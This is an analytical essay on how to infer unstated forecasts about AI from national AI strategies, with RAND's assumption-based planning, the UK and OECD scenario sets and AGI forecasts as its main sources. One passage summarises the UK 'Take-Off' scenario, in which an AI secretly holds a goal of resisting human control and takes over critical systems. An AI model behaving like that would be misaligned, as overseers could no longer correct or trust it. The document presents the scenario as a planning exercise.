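# Implicit Forecasts of AI Development in National AI Strategies

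## What is a national AI strategy, and how can it contain a forecast?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's goals and measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments use them to announce research funding, training schemes, data centres, safety institutes and plans for new laws. Many of these measures take years to produce benefits, and whether they do depends on what AI can do by then, how many people use it and who controls it. Governments seldom write down what they expect on those points.

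In September 2025, Canada's federal government put $9 million into AI Pathways, a programme to teach AI skills to nearly 5,000 energy workers, or roughly $1,800 per worker. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known by its subtitle, *AI for All*, lists the programme among the early efforts to build on. For that money to pay off, energy companies must still want those skills when the courses end, and preferably for some years after. They might not, because the tools could change so much that what the workers learned no longer applies, or the software could get good enough to need no skilled operator. The government writes only that these are the skills "needed to thrive in an evolving sector".

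An *implicit forecast* is a claim about AI's future that a document does not state but that must be true for its measures to work. A plan can contain such a forecast whether or not anyone believed it. A minister may fund training while privately doubting that it will help, or without having thought about the 2030s at all, but the programme will still work only if the forecast is true.

Policy measures differ a lot in how much they assume about the future. The Canadian government plans to track the effects of AI on the labour market through its statistics agency. Those figures will be useful whether AI creates or eliminates jobs, so the plan contains almost no forecast about employment, whereas a course in how to use today's tools contains a fairly specific forecast.

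### Predictions, aspirations and scenarios

In the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration predicts that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it. This is a *stated prediction*, which readers can compare with what happens. Canada's goal of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 is an *aspiration*. It commits the government to try, and missing the goal would not prove that anyone had held a false belief. An aspiration can still rest on an implicit forecast, in this case that AI products will be worth buying for most small firms within eight years.

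Officials do not always separate predictions from aspirations. In a list of outcomes near the front of *AI for All*, the Government of Canada promises to help create "up to 250,000" jobs through AI adoption by 2031. But in the skills chapter, it projects "over 250,000" AI-relevant jobs by the same year, given the right training and support for employers.

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan without assuming that future will come true. The US Action Plan also provides for scenarios. Its full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the Department of Labor house a research hub to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels" on work, and it includes money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. The administration thus prepared for the flat prediction in the plan's introduction to be at least partly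 wrong.

Names are weaker evidence than any of these. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the order uses its term more broadly. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that the new term includes the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition covers even a spam filter, so for now the change of name gives no reason to think that the administration expects any particular level of capability. The president has asked for a proposed new legal definition, which might eventually reveal more.

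### How a strategy differs from a law or a budget

A national AI strategy normally doesn't create duties and rights that courts can enforce, as a law does, or give departments permission to spend, as a budget does. The Canadian government's *AI for All* promises online safety laws and stronger privacy rules, but these create no new duties until Parliament passes them. Its spending also needs separate authorisation. The strategy includes more than C$2 billion of new and already announced spending, as Jack Aldane reports in Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Some of the already announced money, such as $50 million to modernise a public job-matching service, comes from the 2025 budget.

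American executive orders fall in between. The president can use one to give federal agencies binding instructions, but cannot create new funds or, in general, impose new duties on companies without authorisation from Congress. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is typical. It makes every task subject to existing law and available appropriations, and it rules out reading its section on frontier models as authorising compulsory licensing of new models.

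A strategy's legal form affects what happens when one of its assumptions fails. A minister can drop a training target with an announcement. A new president can cancel an executive order in a day, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's main order on AI. A statute that contains a number stays in force until a legislature amends it, even if the number no longer makes sense.

### From one strategy to 95

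Canada published what most scholars regard as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had one. The number reached 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, according to Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched for strategies in 205 countries and coded the contents of 74 documents. They also found another 30 strategies in preparation and five more that governments had called for.

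These totals imply about 12 new countries a year up to 2020 and nine or ten a year since, if the earlier counts used the same definition. That is a little surprising, since ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public in late 2022. It is probably partly because most large economies already had a strategy by then. Governments that responded updated their existing strategy, which doesn't add to a count of countries.

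The first wave of strategies, from 2017 to 2019, dealt mainly with research, talent and broad ethical commitments. Faveri and Bhasin find that the updated, second-generation strategies give more weight to access to computing power, control over data, and safety. This shift probably makes the newer strategies more exposed to forecasting errors. A grant to a university institute can be useful in many different futures, because researchers change direction. But a public supercomputer, which Canada now plans to have by 2031, is a large bet on what kind of hardware will matter and who will need it.

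The count also depends on which documents qualify. Faveri and Bhasin include any document that deals strictly with AI and covers an entire country, whatever its title. They exclude general digital strategies and plans for a single sector, and they treat the European Union's plan as a regional strategy.

### The documents compared

The comparison covers nine governments and uses a looser definition. It treats the EU's plans as equivalent to national ones because much of the law binding AI companies in Europe comes from the EU. It includes China's current five-year plan, which covers the whole economy, because the plan guides state investment in AI. It also includes American executive orders. Each deals with one part of AI policy, but the White House has made much of its recent policy through them.

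The nine are in very different positions. American and Chinese companies train most of the strongest models. The EU has the most extensive binding rules, and the UK has a state institute that tests advanced models. Canada has both the oldest strategy and one of the newest. Japan and South Korea pair their plans with laws meant to promote AI, while India relies largely on voluntary guidelines. Kenya imports most of the AI it uses, as do most of the countries in the count of 95. The sample includes no strategies from Latin America or the Middle East and only one from Africa, so findings about these nine may not apply to other countries.

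| Issuer | Document | Date | Planning horizon | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, White House | America's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | "Near-term"; no end date | Policy plan; agencies act under existing powers |
| United States, president | Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security | June 2026 | First agency tasks due within 30 to 60 days | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for AI developers |
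| United States, president | Executive Order 14434, on "Super Intelligence" | September 2026 | None | Binds agencies' choice of words; leaves statutes unchanged |
| China, State Council | New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | 2030, with stages in 2020 and 2025 | Directs ministries and local governments; not a statute |
| China, State Council | AI Plus opinions | August 2025 | 2035, with stages in 2027 and 2030 | Directs ministries and local governments; not a statute |
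| China, National People's Congress | 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | Guides state bodies; not an ordinary statute |
| European Commission | AI Continent Action Plan | April 2025 | Five to seven years for its longest capacity goal | Policy communication; not binding |
| European Commission | Apply AI Strategy | October 2025 | No single end date | Policy communication; not binding |
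| United Kingdom, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | Mostly to 2030 | Recommendations to government; no statutory force |
| Canada, federal government | AI for All | June 2026 | 2031 and 2034 for its main targets | Policy plan; parts need new laws |
| Japan, Cabinet | AI Basic Plan | December 2025 | No end date; yearly revision intended | Cabinet decision under a 2025 statute |
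| South Korea, National AI Strategy Committee | AI Action Plan | December 2025 (draft) | Deadlines set task by task | Policy plan, alongside a binding AI Basic Act |
| India, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | Short, medium and long term, without dates | Voluntary guidelines |
| Kenya, ministry for information and communications | National AI Strategy | March 2025 | 2025 to 2030 | Policy plan; not a statute |

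Newer documents do not always replace older ones. China's 2017 plan still has its 2030 goal, and the AI Plus opinions and the five-year plan add to it. Because Japan works on a yearly cycle, its row is the most likely to go out of date.

The American position is the least settled. In early October 2026 the administration still put its Action Plan first on its AI policy site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, above later orders that included one on AI for science and another on state AI laws. On a newer site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it promotes the science programme, data centres, exports and education, but offers no successor to the Action Plan. President Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious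 organisations, as the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force may produce a new plan, but until it does, the 2025 Action Plan is the closest thing the United States has to a national strategy.

### Technical terms

The kind of AI *model* that dominates these strategies is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that applies them. *Training* means finding good values for the weights. A developer feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this many times on thousands of specialised chips. *Running* the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task.

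Both take *compute*, or computing power, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. For a standard language model there is a common rule of thumb. If the model has *N* parameters and the developer trains it on *D* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then:

- training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations;
- running takes about 2 × *N* operations for each token the model reads or writes.

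Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running it takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so users would have to put some 30 trillion tokens through it before running it had used as much compute as training it. A popular model can pass that point. Two governments may therefore both ask for "compute" but need rather different things. One that wants its country to train models would need a single huge cluster, while one that wants its firms to use models would need steady capacity for many users.

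A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but governments use the term loosely. Canadian ministers count Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, among a handful of frontier companies in the world. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the US National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their ability to attack or defend computer systems, so a model could easily meet one country's standard and fail the other's.

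The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, modify and run them. Once people have copied the weights, the developer has no practical way to recall them. Open-source AI, in the stricter sense, also includes the code and enough information about the training data for others to rebuild the system. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can change the model or cut off access.

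An *AI agent* is a system that uses a model to work on a task over many steps with little supervision, for example by searching the web, writing and running code, or sending messages. Canada plans to give every post-secondary student access to one.

*Diffusion* is the spread of AI use through firms, public bodies and households, and it can lag far behind what the best models can do. The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as use. In Canada, about one business in eight has formally built AI into its operations, while the Government of Canada reports that nearly half of small-business owners have experimented with generative AI tools.

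## How can an unstated forecast be read out of a policy document?

An analyst can find an implicit forecast by starting with what a government plans to do and working back to what must be true for the plan to succeed. This takes four steps:

1. List the targets and instruments in the document. An *instrument* is any means a government uses to reach a goal, such as a subsidy, law, public service or training scheme.
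2. Ask what must be true of AI for each of them to work.
3. Suppose that this condition is false, and see whether the instrument still serves its goal.
4. Grade the inference as *stated*, *strongly implied* or *only compatible* with the text.

A reader can rule out many candidate forecasts by supposing that each one is false and checking whether the policy would still make sense. A government that opens its health data to AI developers may well expect AI to transform medicine, but if that doesn't happen, doctors and statisticians can still use the data. The forecasts that remain are *load-bearing assumptions*, whose failure would force a significant change of plan.

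A claim is stated if the government writes it anywhere in the document, even in a footnote. A stated claim is not an implicit forecast, but it is worth recording because other inferences may build on it. A claim is strongly implied if a policy instrument would fail if the claim were false, and the government doesn't discuss what to do in that case. A claim is only compatible with the document if the government could have written the same text while believing the opposite.

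Canada's AI courses for energy workers strongly imply that ministers expect lasting demand for the skills. The text is also compatible with a forecast that AI progress will level off, which would keep the training current. It does not imply that forecast, because ministers who expected rapid progress could fund the same courses if they thought better tools would still need skilled operators.

### Assumption-based planning

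The test simplifies a method that researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) described the method soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Military planners had usually extrapolated from trends to a most likely future, but no single future now looked very likely. The RAND researchers instead started with an existing plan and looked for the beliefs it depended on.

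The earlier *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's book of the same title (2002) uses "load-bearing" instead, which is clearer because an assumption can be important in the everyday sense without the plan depending on it. For example, the Army had spent a great deal on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would have changed little if it had fought alone. It also assumed that American long-range weapons would work, and its proposed doctrine would have been in serious trouble if they did not.

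Dewar and colleagues advise looking for choices rather than praiseworthy qualities. An army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about its enemies, whereas a promise to have the highest-quality soldiers reveals nothing, because every army wants good soldiers. Similarly, a government that buys supercomputers with money it could have spent on training has made a choice that some futures would justify better than others, which reveals more than a promise of "trustworthy AI".

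The RAND team relies on the weight of evidence to identify assumptions that planners leave unwritten. The analyst has to show where the plan depends on the assumption and what would go wrong with the plan if the assumption proved false, and to note that the planners never discuss that possibility. The grade "strongly implied" uses the same criteria.

A load-bearing assumption deserves attention mainly if it is also *vulnerable*, meaning that some plausible event could make it false before the plan ends. To find such events, the team asked 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. The participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield, and then had to work out what the Army now did. The team could tell from these questions what the participants thought might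 change, without asking them to predict that it would.

Planners can then choose a *signpost* for a vulnerable assumption, which is an observable event that shows the assumption is failing and the plan needs review. They can also take a *shaping action* to influence whether the assumption holds, or a *hedging action* to prepare for its failure.

The oil company Shell did all of these, in a case that Dewar and colleagues retell from the scenario planner Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, and the platform would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Western Europe informally limited how much of its gas came from the Soviet Union, but a political thaw could end that limit, so Shell's planners watched for Soviet reformers and had Mikhail Gorbachev on their list. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and refused to overpay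 for other companies' oil fields. Its planners also feared a general fall in oil prices, so Shell tried to shape its market by developing a cleaner petrol that it could sell for more.

### A worked example: public computing power in the UK

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers commissioned from the adviser Matt Clifford, recommends expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The resource is a set of publicly funded AI supercomputers for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. Clifford wants to let users train several AI models a year and to keep the country's research capability up to date. Ministers accepted the target in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response*, calling the expansion "critical if the UK is to keep pace". The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) plans to raise capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS"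 (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second) between 2025 and 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion.

If capacity grows by the same factor *g* each year for five years, then

*g*⁵ = 20, so *g* = 20^(1/5) ≈ 1.82,

or 82 percent a year. That is fast by the standards of public infrastructure, but much slower than the growth of the largest AI training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a research group's dashboard that it updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has the same central rate, and notes that it would produce a roughly 3,000-fold rise by 2030. At five times a year, a twentyfold increase takes less than two years.

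Clifford expects AI compute to keep growing rapidly, so the target should not be read as a sign that the British government expects AI development to slow down. In a footnote to the target, he assumes that compute requirements will keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. In a later chapter, he expects frontier training compute to grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029, or 6.3 times a year.

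The two rates, 1.82 and five, also measure growth in different things. The UK target is a speed, in operations per second, whereas training compute is the total number of operations in one training run. A developer can increase that total by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing five by 1.4 leaves growth of about 3.6 times a year from faster chips, more chips or better use of them.

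The frontier figure also tracks a handful of record-breaking models, while the AI Research Resource has many users, some of whom will only run models that others have trained. The British government expects private data centres, rather than the AI Research Resource, to provide the vast majority of the UK's computing power.

Comparing machines with other machines is fairer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that each year the power needs of the leading systems doubled and their performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34. Together, these rates imply that speed grew about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5 times a year. The table extends each rate over five years.

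| What grows | Source | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Multiple of UK target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK public AI research capacity, target | UK government | 1.82 times | 20 times | 1 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Epoch AI | 2.5 times | about 98 times | 5 |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2.7 times | about 140 times | 7 |
| Compute requirements, in Clifford's footnote | UK government | 4 times | about 1,000 times | 50 |
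| Frontier training compute, measured | Epoch AI | 5 times | about 3,100 times | 160 |
| Frontier training compute, in Clifford's later chapter | UK government | 6.3 times | 10,000 times | 500 |

Planned growth falls short on every comparison, by a factor of five to seven for hardware and far more for training runs. The size of the gap also depends on the starting year. According to a one-year progress sheet for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS between 2024 and 2025. Counting from 2024, the target is a 210-fold rise in six years, or 2.4 times a year, which almost matches the growth in chip sales.

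What, then, must be true of AI for the target to serve its purpose? There are at least three candidates.

Clifford says explicitly that researchers will want much more compute. If AI progress slowed and this turned out to be false, the government would have bought more capacity than it needed for AI. But the roadmap describes the existing public systems as routinely oversubscribed, so other scientists could probably use much of the surplus, and the case for buying it depends less on this assumption than it first appears to. Clifford makes a similar argument for the plan as a whole, which he expects to bring large benefits "even if AI progress slows".

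*Chips will get much cheaper for the work they do.* Clifford states this as well. He assumes that by 2030 a pound will buy eight times as much computation, so twenty times the capacity would require only 2.5 times the spending on chips (20 / 8). If a pound bought only four times as much, the bill would double. The budget depends on this assumption, though officials would find out if it was wrong as soon as they asked for quotes. It is also slightly optimistic, because the government will buy many of the machines before 2030, at earlier prices.

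Neither Clifford nor the government says so, but the target depends on researchers being able to do up-to-date work on models that fall further behind the frontier every year. Suppose that training a model for a project in 2025 takes 1 percent of the resource's yearly capacity, and that later projects must keep the same relative distance from the frontier. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, as Clifford assumes, the equivalent project in 2030 would need about 1,000 times the compute. The resource would be only 20 times as large, so the project would take about half of its yearly capacity. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, it would need more than all of it. The roadmap doesn't specify how large a model researchers must be able to train, or what to do if they need larger ones than the resource can handle. This forecast is graded "strongly implied."

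The assumption could well be true. Much good research uses small models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, so a fixed amount of compute produces better models over time. Ministers may be counting on those improvements, but they could have set the same target without thinking about algorithms, so the text is compatible with that inference but does not establish it.

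Safety work is partly exposed to the same risk. The government has promised a dedicated share of the resource to its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Testing a finished model usually takes far less compute than training it, but if the institute came to need experiments on the scale of frontier training, a fixed share would cover less of that work each year.

The roadmap already includes some hedging actions, such as using a range of chip suppliers, combining government machines with rented cloud capacity, and setting aside a portion for new kinds of hardware. It schedules a full strategic review for 2030, when the expansion is due to be complete. A signpost could give ministers an earlier warning, such as the share of the resource that a typical training project uses. That share would more than double each year if Clifford's fourfold rate applied to research. UK Research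 and Innovation, the public research funder, plans to collect a library of real research workloads for testing new machines, and could probably use it to track this share too.

### What studies of many strategies can add

A close reading of one target takes a lot of work, and it can't show whether a government's choices are unusual. Faveri and Bhasin provide a basis for comparison by coding 74 strategy documents, some of which are updates from the same country. They first read the documents for recurring goals, approaches and principles, and built a codebook from them. Then they reread every document, copied out the words that supported each code, and marked each code as present (1) or absent (0).

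Of the 74 documents, 71 support national AI research and 68 commit to ethical use, but only 23 include human rights as a goal and 15 include national security. An analyst can use these figures as base rates. Because almost every government supports AI research, one more government's support is hardly evidence of what it expects from AI, and a choice that few others make is more informative.

The counts are much less informative about the forecasts themselves. A government gets the same score of 1 for a sentence about research as for a billion-pound programme. The codebook has an entry for anticipating changes in the labour market, but it doesn't record whether a government expects more jobs or fewer, and it has no entry for how capable AI will become or how soon. Of the 74 documents, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, so nearly all of those predate ChatGPT. Faveri and Bhasin also left out strategies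 they couldn't find in English.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, took a different approach. Its paper draws on national strategies, bills, technical literature and an expert roundtable in March 2022, and it challenges four assumptions that it finds throughout AI policy:

- AI has unlimited potential to do tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence.
- Countries that want better AI should collect and share as much relevant data as possible.
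- States must develop and deploy AI more widely and quickly than their rivals.
- Developers can build ethical principles into AI.

The list can help an analyst work out what an instrument requires. An analyst looking at a national data library, for instance, should ask whether AI developers will still be short of data when it opens. But a particular government's measures may not depend on a claim that is common across AI policy, so the analyst still has to apply the test to each claim.

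The institute's counterpoints also need testing. It challenged the first assumption by arguing that AI had only imitated narrow aspects of human intelligence and might remain ineffective for some applications for many years. Less than three years after the roundtable, Clifford wrote that AI systems were "increasingly matching or surpassing humans across a range of tasks". A government that had planned around the institute's caution would also have been making a forecast, and a fairly risky one.

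### Objections to the method

Many people contribute to a national strategy, and they may not all expect the same thing. An outside adviser, Matt Clifford, wrote the British plan, a minister commissioned it, and the government adopted the computing target in a separate response. Even Clifford's two growth rates lead to results that differ about tenfold after five years. There may be no single rate that the British government believes.

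The test doesn't depend on what anyone believed. An analyst can record the condition each policy instrument requires and point out where the conditions conflict. But the analyst can't infer from "this target requires slow growth in research needs" that "the UK expects slow growth". Officials may also have chosen an instrument first and then found a forecast to justify it, a possibility that studies of strategies as persuasion take seriously. Dewar and colleagues recommend first listing assumptions without regard to politics, to make it easier to see where politics enters.

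Omissions are also hard to interpret because they may be deliberate. The RAND team distinguishes assumptions that planners haven't recognised from those they suppress. The Army's plan, for example, relied on the unstated assumption that the United States would still have a separate army 15 years later. The planners can hardly have overlooked this, but they had little reason to publish a discussion of the Army's abolition. A government that depends on foreign AI companies might likewise have a plan for losing access to their models but choose not to publish it.

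An analyst should never grade a forecast as strongly implied only because a document is silent on a topic. The analyst also needs to show that a policy instrument would fail without the assumption, and to check related documents. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security is rare in their sample partly because governments write separate security strategies. If so, some of the apparent gaps are topics covered in other documents.

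The most serious objection is that analysts will find what they expect. Almost any strategy can look complacent to someone who thinks AI is about to transform the world, and overhyped to a sceptic. The British target shows how easily this happens, since two correct growth rates seem to imply a forecast of slowdown that the author explicitly rejects.

The RAND team had a good safeguard: after reading the Army's documents, it interviewed the people who wrote them and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Such conversations can also surprise planners. Dewar recalls telling a manufacturing company's head of planning, in late 2000, that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The planner was taken aback, then agreed that the company should consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar invented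 the method and chose this anecdote himself, and he and his colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

Someone working only from published strategies has weaker protections against mistaken inferences. They can quote the passage behind each inference, as Faveri and Bhasin did for each code, though Faveri and Bhasin report no check on whether separate readers would assign the same codes. They can ask whether each policy instrument would also make sense if AI progressed faster or slower than they expect. They can also look for an ordinary explanation, such as a limited budget, before attributing a target to a view about AI. If that explanation accounts for the text equally well, the text is only compatible with the inferred view.

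## Which futures do official scenario exercises treat as plausible?

Testing whether a policy would still work if AI progressed faster or slower than expected requires some idea of how fast or slow progress could be. Two public bodies published scenarios for this purpose in 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, released four in February. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, released five in June. Although both sets come from public bodies, GO-Science states that its scenarios are not government policy, and the OECD published its set as a staff working paper that does not represent the organisation's views.

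### The UK's five scenarios

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to AI's future and are hard to foresee. They are how capable AI becomes, how widely frontier development and access spread, whether AI stays under control and hard to misuse, how much people use it, whether it replaces workers, and how far countries cooperate. The team scored each from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 mark the limits of what it considers plausible by 2030.

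The method comes from a 2023 exercise, which had five uncertainties. Taking only the two extremes of each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the new set, GO-Science added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the evidence and the stories with help from workshops and peer reviewers. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so officials don't necessarily think a future is impossible just because the set omits it.

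| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

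Progress slows after 2028 in both *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In *Slow Burn*, shortages of compute and specialised data and the limits of current model designs cause the slowdown. Investors lose money in a market correction, firms give AI little autonomy, and few workers lose their jobs. In *Open Frontier*, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of compute, and open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. AI becomes cheap, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. But attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems.

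The scenarios *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In *Augmented Growth*, laws, social expectations and scarce compute keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. Dangerous incidents push allied countries to agree on safety standards. In *Transformation Economy*, most users rely on systems from two American companies. Employers automate many remote jobs from 2029, only half of the people they replace find new work, and most of the profits leave the UK.

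In *Take-Off*, automated AI research leads to rapid improvement in AI, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The US government and American companies form a partnership that controls access. Close allies get limited access after a delay of several months, and the public waits longer. During training, the leading system acquired a goal of resisting human control. It hides this goal and now controls critical systems.

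A capability score of 1 still means much better AI than in mid-2026. Even in *Slow Burn*, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. A government's forecast of capability is poor evidence of what it expects for employment. *Open Frontier* has weaker AI than *Augmented Growth* but more job displacement, because firms use AI as a substitute for staff.

GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it concedes that legal or organisational barriers could prevent this. None of its five scenarios shows very capable AI that few firms use. None shows AI that far outperforms experts and stays safely under control either, so a department that wants to plan for fast progress that goes well will have to write its own scenario.

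GO-Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It argues that under deep uncertainty, planners cannot find the answer by collecting more data or calculating probabilities, and do better to test a plan against several different futures. Leaving out probabilities has a practical advantage, since a department that saw "60 percent" beside one scenario would probably plan for that one. But the argument is too strong, because new data can make a scenario much less likely, and a department with a limited budget needs some view of the odds to decide how much to spend preparing for each one.

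The scenarios also leave out any response from the UK government, because a department can't use a scenario to test a new policy if the scenario already contains that policy's effects. The harms in *Take-Off* therefore show what could happen without British intervention, and are not a forecast that ministers will do nothing. The team doesn't apply this rule quite consistently, though. In *Augmented Growth*, the Five Eyes intelligence allies, including the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards.

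### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, deal only with capability. They describe four kinds of progress:

- *Progress Stalls*: AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. It can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up and needs detailed prompting and review.
- *Progress Slows*: AI handles well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days, and people still review its important decisions.
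- *Progress Continues*: AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. It needs only high-level direction, but it still learns poorly from experience.
- *Progress Accelerates*: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own strategic goals. Robots mostly still lag behind people.

The authors drew on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. They rated AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and wrote variants in which one ability lags, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI".

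Their main evidence for continued progress is that models had become predictably better as developers added compute, data and parameters. By October 2025, when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, AI had also reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 47.6 percent of comparisons on precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated the leading system's work at least as good as a person's.

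The argument for expecting a slowdown is that these scaling laws only describe past data. Some researchers think models rely mainly on memorised knowledge and filling gaps between examples. If so, adding compute could stop being worth the cost. Others dispute this, and there is evidence that advanced models do at least some real reasoning. AI also still lagged behind people at learning on the job, handling social situations and solving unfamiliar problems.

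The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted for the OECD had "low confidence in their ability to predict" the rate of progress. The team therefore assigns no probabilities. It concludes that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four scenarios, which does not mean that all four are equally likely.

The upper three trajectories are fairly similar in the two exercises, but the lowest differs. The British set has no counterpart to *Progress Stalls*, and GO-Science expects AI capabilities to keep increasing in every scenario.

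### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Some forecasters give dates, usually for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of these forecasts for RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

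Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Some credible forecasters, including heads of frontier AI companies, expected it within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on compute trends had central estimates in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

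Those survey answers are hard to rely on. A year earlier, the same two medians were 2060 and 2164. The later survey dates from 2023, so it does not reflect the three years of progress since then. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's wording can move the answer by ten to 15 years. Definitions explain part of the disagreement, because fully automating labour requires employers to use the technology as well as developers to build it. But people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, also reach very different conclusions.

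The forecasters' methods are weak too. Too few forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to judge which forecasters are well calibrated. Leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, sometimes because the questions have leaked into training data. Few independent researchers have tested the most influential forecasting models. Forecasts made with different methods have all shifted towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as stronger evidence than the result of any single method. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks, since forecasters read each other's work and use many of the same benchmarks.

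They advise treating a forecast as a scenario to plan for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They also want governments to choose signposts in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The best-known measure of progress towards the first of those events comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate. One way to write such a curve is

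P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a human expert needs and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's *50 percent time horizon*. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

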